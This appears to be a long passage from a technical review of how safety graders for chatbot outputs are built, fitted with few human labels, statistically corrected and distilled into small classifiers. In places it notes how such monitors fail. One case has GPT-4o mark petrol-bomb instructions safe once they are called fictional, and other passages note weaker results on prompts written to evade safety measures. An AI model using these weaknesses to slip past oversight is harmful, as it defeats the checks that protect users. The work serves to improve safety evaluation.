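The paper's headline figure is an accuracy above 80% on language-model annotators. With weights, accuracy exceeds 80% for three of the five annotators on BeaverTails, where the test covered only drugs and weapons, and for none on WildGuardMix. The low recall would matter more to a developer who wanted to use these functions as graders, since the rules for Qwen3-4B reproduce fewer than half of its "unsafe" labels on BeaverTails.

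In a controlled test, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat either weapons or drugs as safe. The function for the weapons-tolerant version relied on drug concepts but not weapon concepts, and the function for the drug-tolerant version did the opposite. So the method can recover a difference between two policies from labels alone, at least when the difference is large and the concept list covers it.

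A function can also predict labels well from concepts that the annotator ignores. To check this, Oesterling and colleagues took outputs that an annotator had labelled unsafe and had GPT-4o make small edits to remove the concepts behind the function's prediction. One edit changed advice on shipping a bomb into advice on shipping a gift. If the annotator had relied on those concepts, the annotator's label should change too. After the edits, the function and the annotator agreed on most outputs, and the researchers concluded that the functions capture what causes the labels.

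This conclusion seems too strong, because an edit can change a label for other reasons. In one case, GPT-4o left instructions for a petrol bomb unchanged but added a note that they were fictional, and then, as the annotator, labelled the new version safe. Any function that copies an annotator well has a related problem. *AnyBottle* (2026) points out that a concept bottleneck trained to match another model may reproduce that model's shortcuts without exposing them.

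### Ambiguous wording and group differences in DICES

The researchers then used human ratings from DICES, a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people, for a total of 43,050 ratings. Users often write harmful messages, but raters are supposed to judge only the chatbot's response. Safety experts also labelled every conversation. The researchers used 54 concepts, including some that described what the user or chatbot was doing, such as "model: changing the subject". A small Qwen model marked the concepts in each conversation, which was practical for so few conversations.

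Oesterling and colleagues fitted rules to each rater's labels and to the experts' labels, then looked for rules that appeared only in the rater's set. Some raters had misread the task and flagged conversations in which only the user had behaved badly. Others flagged responses that changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user, and still others flagged responses that asked follow-up questions about harmful topics. The experts considered both kinds of response safe, but Oesterling and colleagues found that the policy was unclear about how to treat them. A majority vote would hide both the misreading and the ambiguity. Raters who misread the task need better instructions, while the policy's owners need to decide how to treat the ambiguous responses.

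The reply in the running example asks a follow-up question of this sort: where the colleague works. Version 1 settles the case because it forbids only content somebody could act on. If it forbade "harmful responses" instead, careful raters could disagree.

To compare demographic groups, the researchers fitted rules to the majority label within each group. One rule fitted for millennials, but not for older raters, flagged kind responses that changed the subject after a false claim. It applied to a conversation in which the user argued that the Earth was flat and the chatbot eventually asked whether they had seen Mount Everest. A rule fitted for college-educated raters flagged a chatbot for suggesting tea for a cough, while raters with a high-school education or less considered the suggestion safe.

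Oesterling and colleagues also looked at conversations that one group flagged and another passed, and measured how many of them rules unique to the first group could account for. These rules picked out such conversations, though less so for some groups, including white raters. Most groups also had rules for conversations that they considered unsafe and the overall majority considered safe. Adding those rules to the majority's would protect more people's standards. But a new rule can only add flags, so it would also raise the over-flagging rate by the majority's standard. The researchers don't claim that identity causes these differences. With only 350 conversations, a rule that combines three or four concepts may rest on very few examples.

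### Weighing harms against benefits

With non-negative weights, the phishing leaflet can't get any credit for teaching people to protect themselves. An earlier system, *SAFETYANALYST* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), grades a user's request by considering what would happen if an AI system complied, then subtracting the benefits from the harms.

For each request, a large model lists everyone who might be affected, the actions that could harm or benefit them, and the effects of each action. It also rates how likely, how large and how immediate each effect would be. Five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced 18.5 million such features for about 19,000 requests. Li and colleagues used these to train two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one to list harms and one to list benefits. A separate function adds up the effects:

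$$H = \sum_{e} d_e \, a_e \, p_e \, s_e \, t_e$$

The sum runs over every effect $e$ listed for every person and action. Each effect has weights for the type of action ($a_e$), its likelihood ($p_e$), its size ($s_e$) and its immediacy ($t_e$). The factor $d_e$ discounts benefits and delayed effects, and benefits count as negative. A request is unsafe if $H$ is above zero. Li and colleagues fitted the function's 28 parameters to 250 harmful and 250 benign requests. After fitting, a benefit counted about 8% as much as a harm.

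One of their examples is the question "Can you explain how phishing scams work?" The three largest harms, all classed as deception, contribute 0.21, 0.07 and 0.07. The three largest benefits, such as better security training, contribute −0.13 each. With the smaller effects included, the total is −0.05, so the question is barely safe. A developer who wanted a stricter grader could raise the weight for deception by 20%. That would add 0.07 from those three harms alone and make the question unsafe, but it would also raise the score of every other request that involves deception.

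Li and colleagues report that SafetyAnalyst averaged an F1 of 81.2 across public benchmarks, compared with 71.7 for WildGuard and 81.6 for GPT-4. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. This average is a poor measure of over-flagging, because 88% of the items come from two benchmarks made up of unsafe requests. On WildGuardTest, which also includes safe requests, SafetyAnalyst scored slightly below WildGuard on ordinary requests (90.9 against 91.7) and further below on requests written to evade safety measures (79.6 against 85.5).

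### Does the split make a grader easier to update?

The case for separating concepts from weights rests on three premises:

1. Facts about a text do not change when the policy does.
2. The policy affects verdicts only through the weights or rules in $f$.
3. Fitting those weights or rules takes few labels.

If all three hold, then after a policy change a developer can keep the encoder, refit $f$ on a small number of new verdicts, and regrade all 50,000 stored outputs almost immediately.

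Whether a reply contains a message the user could send doesn't depend on the policy version. In the test with weapons and drugs, one encoder served two opposite policies. But a label such as "offensive content" already contains a judgment. If the policy's owners decide that quoting a slur in a history lesson is no longer offensive, the old labels are wrong, and changing the weights won't correct them.

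People judge even simple features differently depending on what they think their answers will be used for. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms* with pictures of clothes, meals and dogs, and with online comments. Some participants saw a rule, such as a school meal policy, and said whether each item broke it. Others said only whether each item had the features named in the rule, such as high sugar content, and the researchers counted any such feature as a violation. Each group supplied 20 labels for each of 2,000 items in all four settings.

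The two methods should logically give the same verdicts, but participants who judged violations directly found fewer. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothes and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. The participants who judged directly also reported 11 of the 12 features less often. Models trained on the factual answers wrongly flagged more items than models trained on direct judgments.

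A developer who writes rules by hand over factual marks should therefore expect some over-flagging. Fitting $f$ to people's verdicts can correct part of it, because $f$ can learn to require more evidence. But a yes-or-no mark doesn't record whether a feature was obvious or borderline, and the two groups generally differed more on contentious items. The problem may be smaller for text, since only 3.5% of the comments got significantly different labels from the two groups, compared with 38% of the meals.

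**Clauses that need a new concept.** Version 2 of the policy in the running example forbids agreeing to help with a harmful request, but none of the developer's four concepts covers offers of help. The reply that offers to help with the password trick and a reply that refuses to help trick the colleague both have only the deception mark. Any weights or rules must therefore give both replies the same verdict, although version 2 forbids the offer and allows the refusal.

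The developer has to add a concept, "offers to help", and mark every output for it. Giving the concept a weight isn't enough if the other weights stay the same. The reply's sum is currently −0.6, so the new weight must be above 0.6 for the offer to be judged unsafe. But a friendly reply that offers to help with baking and gives the bread recipe has a sum of −0.5 before the new concept counts, so the weight must be below 0.5 for that reply to be judged safe. The developer must therefore refit the other weights too, or add the rule "deception or harm AND offers to help". That rule would still flag an offer to help write the leaflet on spotting phishing, so the list probably also needs a concept for what the user is trying to do.

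SafetyAnalyst has similar gaps. Li and colleagues suggest that a business could get the phishing question labeled unsafe by raising the weight for financial loss, but none of the 28 parameters is specific to financial loss. When a user asked for a post persuading parents to feed honey to infants, the system failed to list the physical harm to the infants, and changing the weights can't make up for a missing harm. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes the same limit in image moderation, where a detector trained only on sexual content can't be reused to find self-harm.

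A developer could start with a much longer list to try to cover future clauses, but that increases the risk of leakage. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) notes that designers have to trade off accuracy, the completeness of the list and the reliability of interventions. *Caption Bottleneck Models* replaces the list with a written description of each image, and a second model predicts the label from that description. A description could cover things nobody had thought to list, but one written before version 2 might still leave out the offer of help.

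A function with few weights can learn from few examples. SafetyAnalyst used 500 examples to fit its 28 parameters. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) combined about 20 features, mostly yes-or-no statements such as "contains a short apology", into a score for training OpenAI chatbots. About 300 requests per category were enough to fit the weights. However, a model wrote four responses to specification for each request, and the target rankings came from the written rules, so the figure isn't a count of human labels on real traffic.

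Real traffic may contain few examples of the behaviour that a new clause forbids. If 2% of the 50,000 outputs are bare offers of help, 400 randomly chosen outputs will include about eight of them, which is very few for fitting a new weight. The developer can instead select outputs that are more useful to label, but then the number of labels needed depends on how well the developer selects them.

The count also leaves out the work of reading the facts, which is often harder than combining them. Mu and colleagues hand-labelled 518 responses to tune the prompts that check their statements. Their largest model judged the statements with 93.6% accuracy, but successively smaller models reached only 74.8%, 68.1% and 43.8%. Small models have improved since then, but a developer still has to test the encoder on each concept. People found only 54% of the harmful effects listed by Li and colleagues'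 small models plausible.

Reading the facts also takes time on every new output, even if the policy never changes. SafetyAnalyst took 6.12 seconds per request on one GPU, compared with 0.22 seconds for WildGuard. At those speeds, 50,000 requests would take about 85 hours with SafetyAnalyst and about three with WildGuard.

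## How many human labels are needed, and for what

The developer in the running example can pay for 400 human labels, and those labels have four uses. Some state the criterion, by showing the teacher model and the policy's owners where the line between safe and unsafe falls. Some fit the grader, by setting its weights or training it. Some calibrate its scores. The rest test the finished grader. Each use calls for different outputs:

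| Use | What the labels settle | Outputs to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the criterion | What counts as a violation | Hard and contrasting cases |
| Fitting the grader | Its weights or parameters | Varied cases, including rare violations |
| Calibrating its scores | What a score means, and where the threshold goes | The same mix as the traffic, or weights that restore it |
| Testing it | Recall, over-flagging rate and violation rate | A random sample, or one with known selection probabilities |

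Calibration can be badly distorted if the calibration set has the wrong mix of safe and unsafe outputs. Suppose 10% of the traffic is unsafe, but the developer calibrates on a set that is half unsafe. Among outputs that score 0.8 in that set, there are four unsafe ones for every safe one. The ratio of safe to unsafe outputs is nine times higher in the traffic, so at the same score there are four unsafe outputs for every nine safe ones, and only 31% are unsafe.

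### Why test labels have to be new

Testing a grader on labels that the developer has already used for another purpose makes it look better than it is. This happens with concepts chosen to fit a set of labels, and with a trained grader, which can memorize its training items. It also happens with calibration, even though that may set only one or two numbers, because a threshold that gave the best results on 30 unsafe outputs will usually do worse on the next 30.

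Choosing between finished graders has the same effect. Suppose ten graders all have a true recall of 80% and make independent errors. On a test set with 30 unsafe outputs, the best of the ten will show a recall of about 90% on average, just by luck. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore tell developers to choose a grader on one set of labels and test it on another. Developers who must reuse a set need a stricter statistical test that allows for the number of comparisons. Test labels can still be used to train the next version of the grader, but that version then needs a new test set.

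### Labels for stating the criterion and fitting the grader

AutoMetrics levelled off at about 80 labels. If the developer uses 100 for stating, fitting and calibrating, 300 remain for testing.

A more flexible function needs more labels. The developer's logistic regression has one weight per concept. A table with a separate estimate for every combination of marks could capture any interaction between concepts. But four yes-or-no concepts have 16 combinations and ten have 1,024, so a few hundred labels would leave most of the larger table empty.

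Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, measured this trade-off for panels of up to seven model judges, whose verdicts take the place of the concept marks. They compared a full table with simpler methods, such as weighted sums, on four public datasets, using 20 to 800 labels for fitting. The simpler methods had lower error in 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and number of labels, and in 11 of those the gap was too large to attribute to chance. The table did better on artificial data in which the right answer depended jointly on six verdicts. Its mean squared error on this data fell from 0.224 with 16 labels to 0.061 once the labels covered every combination of verdicts, which took up to 512 labels.

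Zhu and colleagues suggest dividing labels 1:2:1 by default among proposing candidate panels, fitting them and choosing the best one. This leaves none for a final test, so a developer has to set test labels aside before dividing the rest.

The developer can also choose which concepts people check on which outputs, instead of paying for every concept on every output. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) tried this on a reward model, which scores chatbot responses during training. The model predicts ten concepts, such as correctness, safety and readability, and weights them according to the prompt. Each label indicates which of two responses is better on one concept.

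In each round, the method requests the labels with the highest expected information gain. The gain is high when plausible versions of the model give confident but conflicting answers. If every version is equally uncertain, the pair may be ambiguous, and a label would add little information. On UltraFeedback, a public collection of chatbot responses, concept accuracy rose faster with this method than with random choice, averaged over five runs. Picking the pairs with the highest predicted variance made little difference.

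However, all the strategies were about equally accurate at predicting which response was better overall, so better concepts did not lead to better verdicts. The labels also came from GPT-4o instead of people. Human labels would probably be less consistent, so the advantage might be smaller with them.

Sometimes the definition of the verdict shows which label is worth more. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that look up documents and answer questions from them. A system behaved well if it answered correctly when it had found the right documents, and declined to answer when it had not. A simple text match shows whether it declined. Whether it found the right documents then settles the verdict in three of the four cases, so people need to check the answer only when the system found the right documents and did not decline. For one system, labels on the documents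 alone carried 66% of the information in a full set of labels, compared with 29% for labels on the answers alone.

Similarly, both rules in the running example require "deception or harm", so an output without that concept is safe whatever else it contains. The developer could have people check for that concept first and skip the others when it is absent.

### How precisely 300 labels measure recall

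Suppose a test set contains $m$ unsafe outputs and the grader's true recall is $r$. The grader flags each unsafe output with probability $r$, so the number it flags has a binomial distribution with variance $m\,r(1-r)$. Measured recall is this number divided by $m$, which divides the variance by $m^2$. The standard error, or typical size of the chance error, is therefore

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{m}}$$

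Only unsafe outputs count towards $m$. If 10% of the 300 test outputs are unsafe, $m$ is 30. At a recall of 0.8, the standard error is then √(0.16/30) = 0.073, or about 7 points, and a 95% interval, roughly two standard errors either way, runs from 65% to 95%. If half of the outputs are unsafe, $m$ is 150, the standard error is about 3 points, and the interval runs from 73% to 87%.

Halving the error takes four times as many unsafe outputs. Feng and colleagues confirmed this relationship on Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, by varying the human-labelled set from 25 to 100 items. But the formula fails at the extremes. If a grader catches all 30 unsafe outputs, the formula gives an error of zero, even though a grader with a true recall of 90% would catch all 30 about 4% of the time.

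The standard error of the over-flagging rate has the same formula, with the number of safe outputs in place of $m$. At a rate of 5%, it is 1.3 points with 270 safe outputs and 1.8 points with 150. Raising the unsafe share of the test set from 10% to 50% therefore makes the over-flagging estimate only slightly less precise, and it more than halves the standard error of recall. But to find 150 unsafe outputs by random sampling, people would have to label about 1,500 outputs if 10% of the traffic is unsafe, and 15,000 if 1% is.

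### Finding more violations and weighting them back

Nobody knows which outputs are unsafe before labelling them, so the developer needs a signal that picks out likely violations. The grader's own verdict is an obvious choice, but it works badly. Suppose the small grader flags 6,000 of the 50,000 outputs, and people label 150 flagged and 150 passed outputs (the counts are invented):

| | Flagged | Passed |
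|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 6,000 | 44,000 |
| Labelled | 150 | 150 |
| Found to be unsafe | 93 | 3 |
| Outputs represented by each label | 40 | 293 |
| Estimated unsafe outputs | 3,720 | 880 |

The labelled sample contains 96 violations, of which the grader flagged 93, for an apparent recall of 97%. This is far too high, because people labelled one in 40 of the outputs the grader flagged but only one in 293 of those it passed. To correct the estimate, the developer weights each label by the number of outputs it represents. Recall is then 3,720 / 4,600, or 81%.

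Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate then depends heavily on the three missed violations, and a fourth would lower it to 76%. Its standard error is about 9 points, slightly larger than with 300 random labels, even though those would include only about 28 violations. The 3-point error applies only if all unsafe outputs, including those the grader misses, were equally likely to be sampled.

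A signal that does not depend on the small grader works better. Suppose the teacher model picks out 8,000 outputs that contain 90% of all violations. With 170 human labels on those outputs and 130 on the rest, the standard error falls to about 5 points, provided the small grader has the same recall in both groups. The improvement is smaller if the small grader misses many of the same violations as the teacher, which is likely if it was trained on the teacher's labels.

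*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses only 5 to 50 human labels to estimate how closely a model judge's scores correlate with people's. It looks for a typical sample to label rather than one with many violations. Other large models first score every item, and the method measures how well the judge agrees with them on the full set. It then draws 20 random subsets, and people label the one where this agreement is closest to the full-set figure.

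Unell and colleagues tested this in 75 settings, pairing five judges with 15 sets of human ratings of summaries, stories and medical texts. The average error was 18.7% lower than with a random subset, and the method needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same error. In their most expensive example, with experts paid $500 an hour, it saved 25 labels and about $1,042.

The method had a lower average error than random selection in 84% of comparisons, but it beat random selection in only 54% of individual trials, and in about half of those with 50 labels, so a developer who draws a single test set can't count on an improvement. The method measures correlation, not recall. If violations are rare, a subset of 50 outputs could match the full set's agreement and contain no violations.

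### From the flag rate to the violation rate

The developer usually wants to report how often the AI system breaks the policy. The share of outputs that the grader flags is a biased estimate, because it includes false flags and leaves out missed violations. If $v$ is the true violation rate and specificity is 1 minus the over-flagging rate, then

$$\text{flag rate} = \text{recall}\cdot v + (1-\text{specificity})(1-v)$$

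Solving for $v$ gives

$$v = \frac{\text{flag rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

With a flag rate of 12%, a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected violation rate is 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9.3%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges. With this grader, the raw flag rate is too high when fewer than 20% of outputs are unsafe and too low when more are.

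When most outputs are safe, an error in the estimated specificity changes the corrected violation rate much more than an equal error in recall. Lowering specificity from 0.95 to 0.94 would reduce the corrected rate from 9.3% to 8.1%, whereas lowering recall from 0.80 to 0.79 would raise it only to 9.5%. A test set that is half unsafe is therefore good for measuring recall but less suited to correcting the violation rate. With 300 labels, the corrected rate has a standard error of 2.2 points if half the set is unsafe, and 1.9 points if the set is random. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten safe and ten unsafe items first, then using the error rates on those to decide how to divide the remaining labels between safe and unsafe items. In this example, their rule would give nearly four safe outputs for every unsafe one.

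The developer could also ignore the grader and count the violations among 300 randomly chosen outputs labeled by humans. The standard error would be 1.7 points, compared with 1.9 using the grader. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats human labels alone. If recall and specificity are equal, both must be above 85% even when half of the outputs are unsafe, and by their formula both must be about 99% when only 1% are unsafe. None of the seven judges they assessed on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

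The denominator of the correction, recall + specificity − 1, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags safe and unsafe outputs equally often. A small J magnifies every error in the estimates. J can also differ between the systems under test, as Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, where two judges marked exam answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. When Fiedler corrected both models' results using labels for only one model's answers, one comparison ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence.

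A developer runs the same risk by measuring recall and specificity once and reusing them for each new version of the chatbot. Suppose a new version is chattier, and the grader's specificity on its outputs drops from 0.95 to 0.92. If the true violation rate is still 9.3%, the flag rate rises to 14.7%, and correcting it with the old values gives 13.0%. The developer would conclude that the new version is less safe, although only the grader's accuracy has changed. Some new labels for each version would reveal the drop in specificity.

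Sometimes the developer only needs evidence that the violation rate is below a limit. Feng and colleagues convert the limit into a flag rate. For a limit of 10%, the grader in the running example would flag 12.5% of all outputs if exactly 10% were unsafe. The researchers then lower this threshold to allow for chance errors in the flag rate, recall and over-flagging rate, so that a system over the limit has only about a 5% chance of passing. With 300 random labels, the threshold drops to 10.2%. The chatbot fails because its flag rate is 12%, even though its estimated violation rate of 9.3% is under the limit. With a limit of 15%, the threshold would be 13.6% and the chatbot would pass.

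The theorem behind the 5% guarantee includes an error term that disappears only as the samples grow, although the paper describes the guarantee as valid for finite samples. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare. They tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and responses from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot. It passed acceptable systems more often than a test based on human labels alone when the judge was accurate, but could do worse when the judge was weak. An idealized version given the judge's exact recall and over-flagging rate outperformed every practical method, so having to estimate those two numbers from a small sample substantially weakens the test.

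### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a few human labels to correct an estimate made from many machine labels, without estimating recall or specificity. The developer subtracts the human violation rate from the grader's flag rate on a random labelled sample, then subtracts that difference from the flag rate on all outputs.

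Suppose people find violations in 33 of 300 random outputs (11%), while the grader flags 42 of the same outputs (14%). The grader's flag rate is 3 points too high on this sample. It flags 12% of all 50,000 outputs, so the estimated violation rate is 12% − 3%, or 9%. The human labels alone would have given 11%. But the grader flagged a larger share of the sample than of the full set, which suggests the sample happened to have an unusually high violation rate.

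A weaker grader deserves less influence. A refined version, PPI++, adds a factor $\lambda$:

$$\hat{v} = V_L + \lambda\,(F - F_L)$$

Here $V_L$ is the human violation rate in the labelled sample, $F_L$ is the grader's flag rate in that sample, and $F$ is its flag rate on all outputs. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 uses only the human labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value for this grader is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 11% + 0.6 × (12% − 14%), or 9.8%.

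Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas for these methods. For the running example, with 300 random labels and a true violation rate of 9.3%, the formulas give the following standard errors:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1.7 points |
| Correction by recall and specificity | 1.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.5 points |
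| PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ | 1.2 points |

Without the grader, the developer would need about 540 human labels to match PPI++. Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has lower variance than correcting for the grader's recall and specificity.

The gain depends on how closely the grader's verdicts match people's. The variance formula implies that, with unlimited machine labels, PPI++ reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the two sets of verdicts. In the running example, that is 45%. For a grader with 90% recall and a 5% over-flagging rate, on traffic with 1% violations, it is 13%, because most of the flags are false. In that case, 300 human labels combined with the grader would give the same precision as about 345 human labels alone.

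These methods usually require a random sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most such work on AI evaluation assumes that earlier results do not influence which items people label next.

 The method in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* relaxes this assumption, but it ranks models and does not estimate violation rates.

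A sample with extra violations causes a large error if the developer forgets the weights. Suppose people mark half of the labelled set as unsafe and the grader in the running example flags 42.5% of it. Plain prediction-powered inference would add the 7.5-point difference to the overall flag rate and report a violation rate of 19.5%, about twice the true figure. Lee and colleagues point out that the correction by recall and specificity avoids this error, as long as the grader treats unsafe outputs in the labelled set the same way as those in the traffic. That would not hold if the developer filled the set with unusually blatant violations.

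A poor judge adds little even when the statistical model allows for its errors. Von Däniken and colleagues used a Bayesian model of this kind to combine 200 labelled answers from one question-answering system with up to 5,000 that only GPT-4o-mini had judged. The extra answers reduced the average error in the system's estimated success rate only from 2.32 to 2.30 points, and narrowed the 95% interval only from 12.5 to 11.5 points. For the measure of good behaviour described earlier, the interval narrowed from 9.4 to 8.0 points.

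The judge accepted 88% of the correct answers but also 43% of the wrong ones. It rated 57% of the answers correct, when only about 30% were. The correction formula corrects this bias well, giving an estimate of (0.57 − 0.43) / (0.88 − 0.43), or 31%. But the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the reference labels is only about 0.17, so even with unlimited judge labels, the 200 reference labels would give an estimate only as precise as about 240 reference labels alone.

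The judge may be better than these figures suggest. The reference labels came from exact matches with a stored answer, so a correct answer in different words counted as wrong. A developer can estimate the same correlation from the first hundred or so human labels, before paying for a large model to judge thousands of outputs.

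## How a small model is trained to apply the criteria

A few hundred human labels can be enough to fit the weights on a short list of concepts, but a model that reads an output's text directly usually needs thousands of labelled examples. The teacher model can supply them. Training a small model to reproduce a larger model's judgments is called distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015.

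### Distillation step by step

The developer in the running example first draws 5,000 unlabelled outputs from the 50,000, each with the request it answers. These must not include any of the 300 outputs in the reference set, or close copies of them. The teacher model then gives each of the 5,000 outputs a verdict under version 1 of the policy. With many models, the developer can also get a probability by comparing how likely "unsafe" and "safe" are as the next word of the answer. If a provider returns only text, the developer can ask ten times and use the share of "unsafe" answers instead.

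Training then adjusts the small grader to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its scores are from the teacher's labels. Let $q$ be the small grader's score for one output. If the teacher gives a hard label $y$ (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe), the usual loss is

$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\big[\,y\log q + (1-y)\log(1-q)\,\big]$$

If the teacher gives a probability $t$, that probability replaces the label:

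$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\big[\,t\log q + (1-t)\log(1-q)\,\big]$$

The two losses treat doubtful cases differently. Suppose the teacher gives a 0.6 probability that an output is unsafe. The hard label is then 1, and raising the small grader's score from 0.6 to 0.95 cuts the hard loss from 0.51 to 0.05. The same change raises the soft loss from 0.67 to 1.23, because that loss is lowest when $q$ equals $t$. Soft labels therefore carry information about which cases are close, but they help only if the teacher's probabilities reflect how doubtful each case is. A teacher that always answers 0.99 or 0.01 is in effect giving hard labels.

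When few training outputs are unsafe, a small grader can reach a low loss by scoring nearly everything as safe. A common remedy is to multiply the unsafe part of the loss by a weight $w$. This also changes what the scores mean. For outputs that are unsafe with probability $p$, the weighted loss is lowest at

$$q = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

With $w = 3$, an output with a 25% chance of being unsafe gets a score of 0.5. The scores are no longer calibrated, and a threshold of 0.5 flags the same outputs that a threshold of 0.25 would flag without the weight.

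The developer therefore uses human labels to set the threshold. Suppose the developer uses 60 of the 100 labels not reserved for testing, and 20 of those 60 are "unsafe". For a recall of about 90%, the developer picks the highest threshold at which the small grader still flags 18 of those 20. Tuning the threshold to the teacher's labels would make the small grader agree more with the teacher, but it would not correct the teacher's mistakes.

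The last step is a test on the reference set, which the teacher must not have labelled.

### A recipe for ordinary processors

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, August 2026) describes a worked version of this procedure for classifiers that need no graphics card. The classifiers sort user prompts, not AI outputs, into seven categories of harm, such as self-harm and hate, but the training steps are the same.

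The researchers chose the teacher by testing candidates on their reference set. Llama Guard 3 8B, an open safety classifier from Meta, had the highest macro-F1 (0.517) and the lowest over-flagging rate (6.8%). Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the seven categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. Models above 8 billion parameters did not run efficiently on their hardware, so a larger teacher might have done better. Llama Guard labelled about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets in roughly eight hours on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

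The reference set has 6,361 prompts, and its labels come from the categories each source benchmark had already assigned. If the teacher had labelled these prompts, it would have scored perfectly by definition, and nobody could have measured the gap between teacher and student. The researchers also removed any training prompt that matched a test prompt. However, nobody used human judgment to check how the benchmarks' categories were mapped to the seven new ones. The scores on this set are also probably slightly too high for the teacher, because the researchers picked the teacher for its results on the same set.

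The table compares the teacher with five of its students. The standard prompts come from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark, and the over-flagging rate is measured on 600 harmless prompts.

| Model | Parameters | Macro-F1, standard prompts | Macro-F1, adversarial prompts | Over-flagging rate | Median time on a desktop processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 8 billion | 0.556 | 0.588 | 4.8% | not measured |
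| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 0.503 | 0.568 | 3.8% | 128 ms |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 0.500 | 0.618 | 10.3% | 24 ms |
| MiniLM-L6 | 22 million | 0.499 | 0.596 | 20.7% | 8 ms |
| TextCNN | 4 million | 0.451 | 0.502 | 20.8% | 0.4 ms |
| Word and letter counts with logistic regression | – | 0.529 | 0.533 | 25.2% | 1.1 ms |

DistilBERT had a recall of 77% on the simpler question of whether a prompt is harmful at all, compared with 74% for the teacher and 71% for the Qwen student. DistilBERT takes 24 milliseconds per prompt, so it would process 50,000 prompts in about 20 minutes, though chatbot outputs are often longer and would take more time. The Qwen figure of 128 milliseconds is for a compressed version, which had a lower macro-F1 of 0.467 on standard prompts.

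The students differ much more in over-flagging rate than in macro-F1. The simplest student, which only counts words and short strings of letters, had the best macro-F1 on standard prompts but flagged a quarter of the harmless ones. Many of those prompts only looked harmful, and a model that relies on vocabulary can't distinguish them from prompts that are harmful.

Of the distilled students, only the Qwen student raised fewer false alarms than its teacher (23 against 29 in 600 prompts), and the confidence intervals overlap. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that the distilled students reduce false alarms. The harmless prompts came from datasets that had also supplied training prompts, so the students had seen similar text.

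When da Cruz Filho and colleagues removed components of their method one at a time, only the weighting of rare categories clearly mattered. Without it, TextCNN's recall fell from 49% to 26%, and its over-flagging rate fell from 17% to 9%. A higher threshold would also lower both rates. Every model in the study used a threshold of 0.5, so the experiment does not show how much of the lost recall a lower threshold would have restored.

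All the models did badly on the harmful advice category, with F1 scores between 0.29 and 0.42 for the teachers and the three strongest neural students. The researchers blame the category's definition, because the failure appeared at every model size. That's a reasonable guess, but the students all learned from one teacher's labels, so their failures aren't independent evidence that the definition is at fault.

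### One predictor for each concept

When a student trained only on verdicts makes a mistake, the developer can't easily tell which part of the judgment went wrong. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into a Graph of Concept Predictors*, Yu and Zhao (2026) split the judgment into yes-or-no concepts and give each one its own small predictor. Their teacher, LLaMA-3-70B, lists the concepts a human annotator would check and names the earlier concepts each one depends on. It then labels the training texts on every concept and on the final answer.

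The student copies this structure. A fixed encoder turns the text into a list of numbers. Each predictor reads those numbers together with the answers for the concepts it depends on. In a restaurant review, for example, the predictors for food and service feed one for the overall impression, which feeds the final label. The training loss is

$$L = -\sum_j \lambda_j \log p_j\big(v_j \mid h_0,\, v_{\text{pa}(j)}\big)$$

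where $v_j$ is the teacher's label for concept $j$, $h_0$ is the encoded text, $v_{\text{pa}(j)}$ are the teacher's labels for the concepts that $j$ depends on, and $\lambda_j$ is a weight. During training each predictor receives the teacher's labels for those earlier concepts instead of the other predictors' guesses. Each term of the sum therefore involves only one predictor, and the developer can retrain that predictor while the rest stay fixed.

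To trace an error, the method first corrects everything that feeds into a predictor and records the loss on the final label. It then also corrects the predictor's own answer and measures how much the loss drops. That drop is the part of the loss that the predictor causes by itself.

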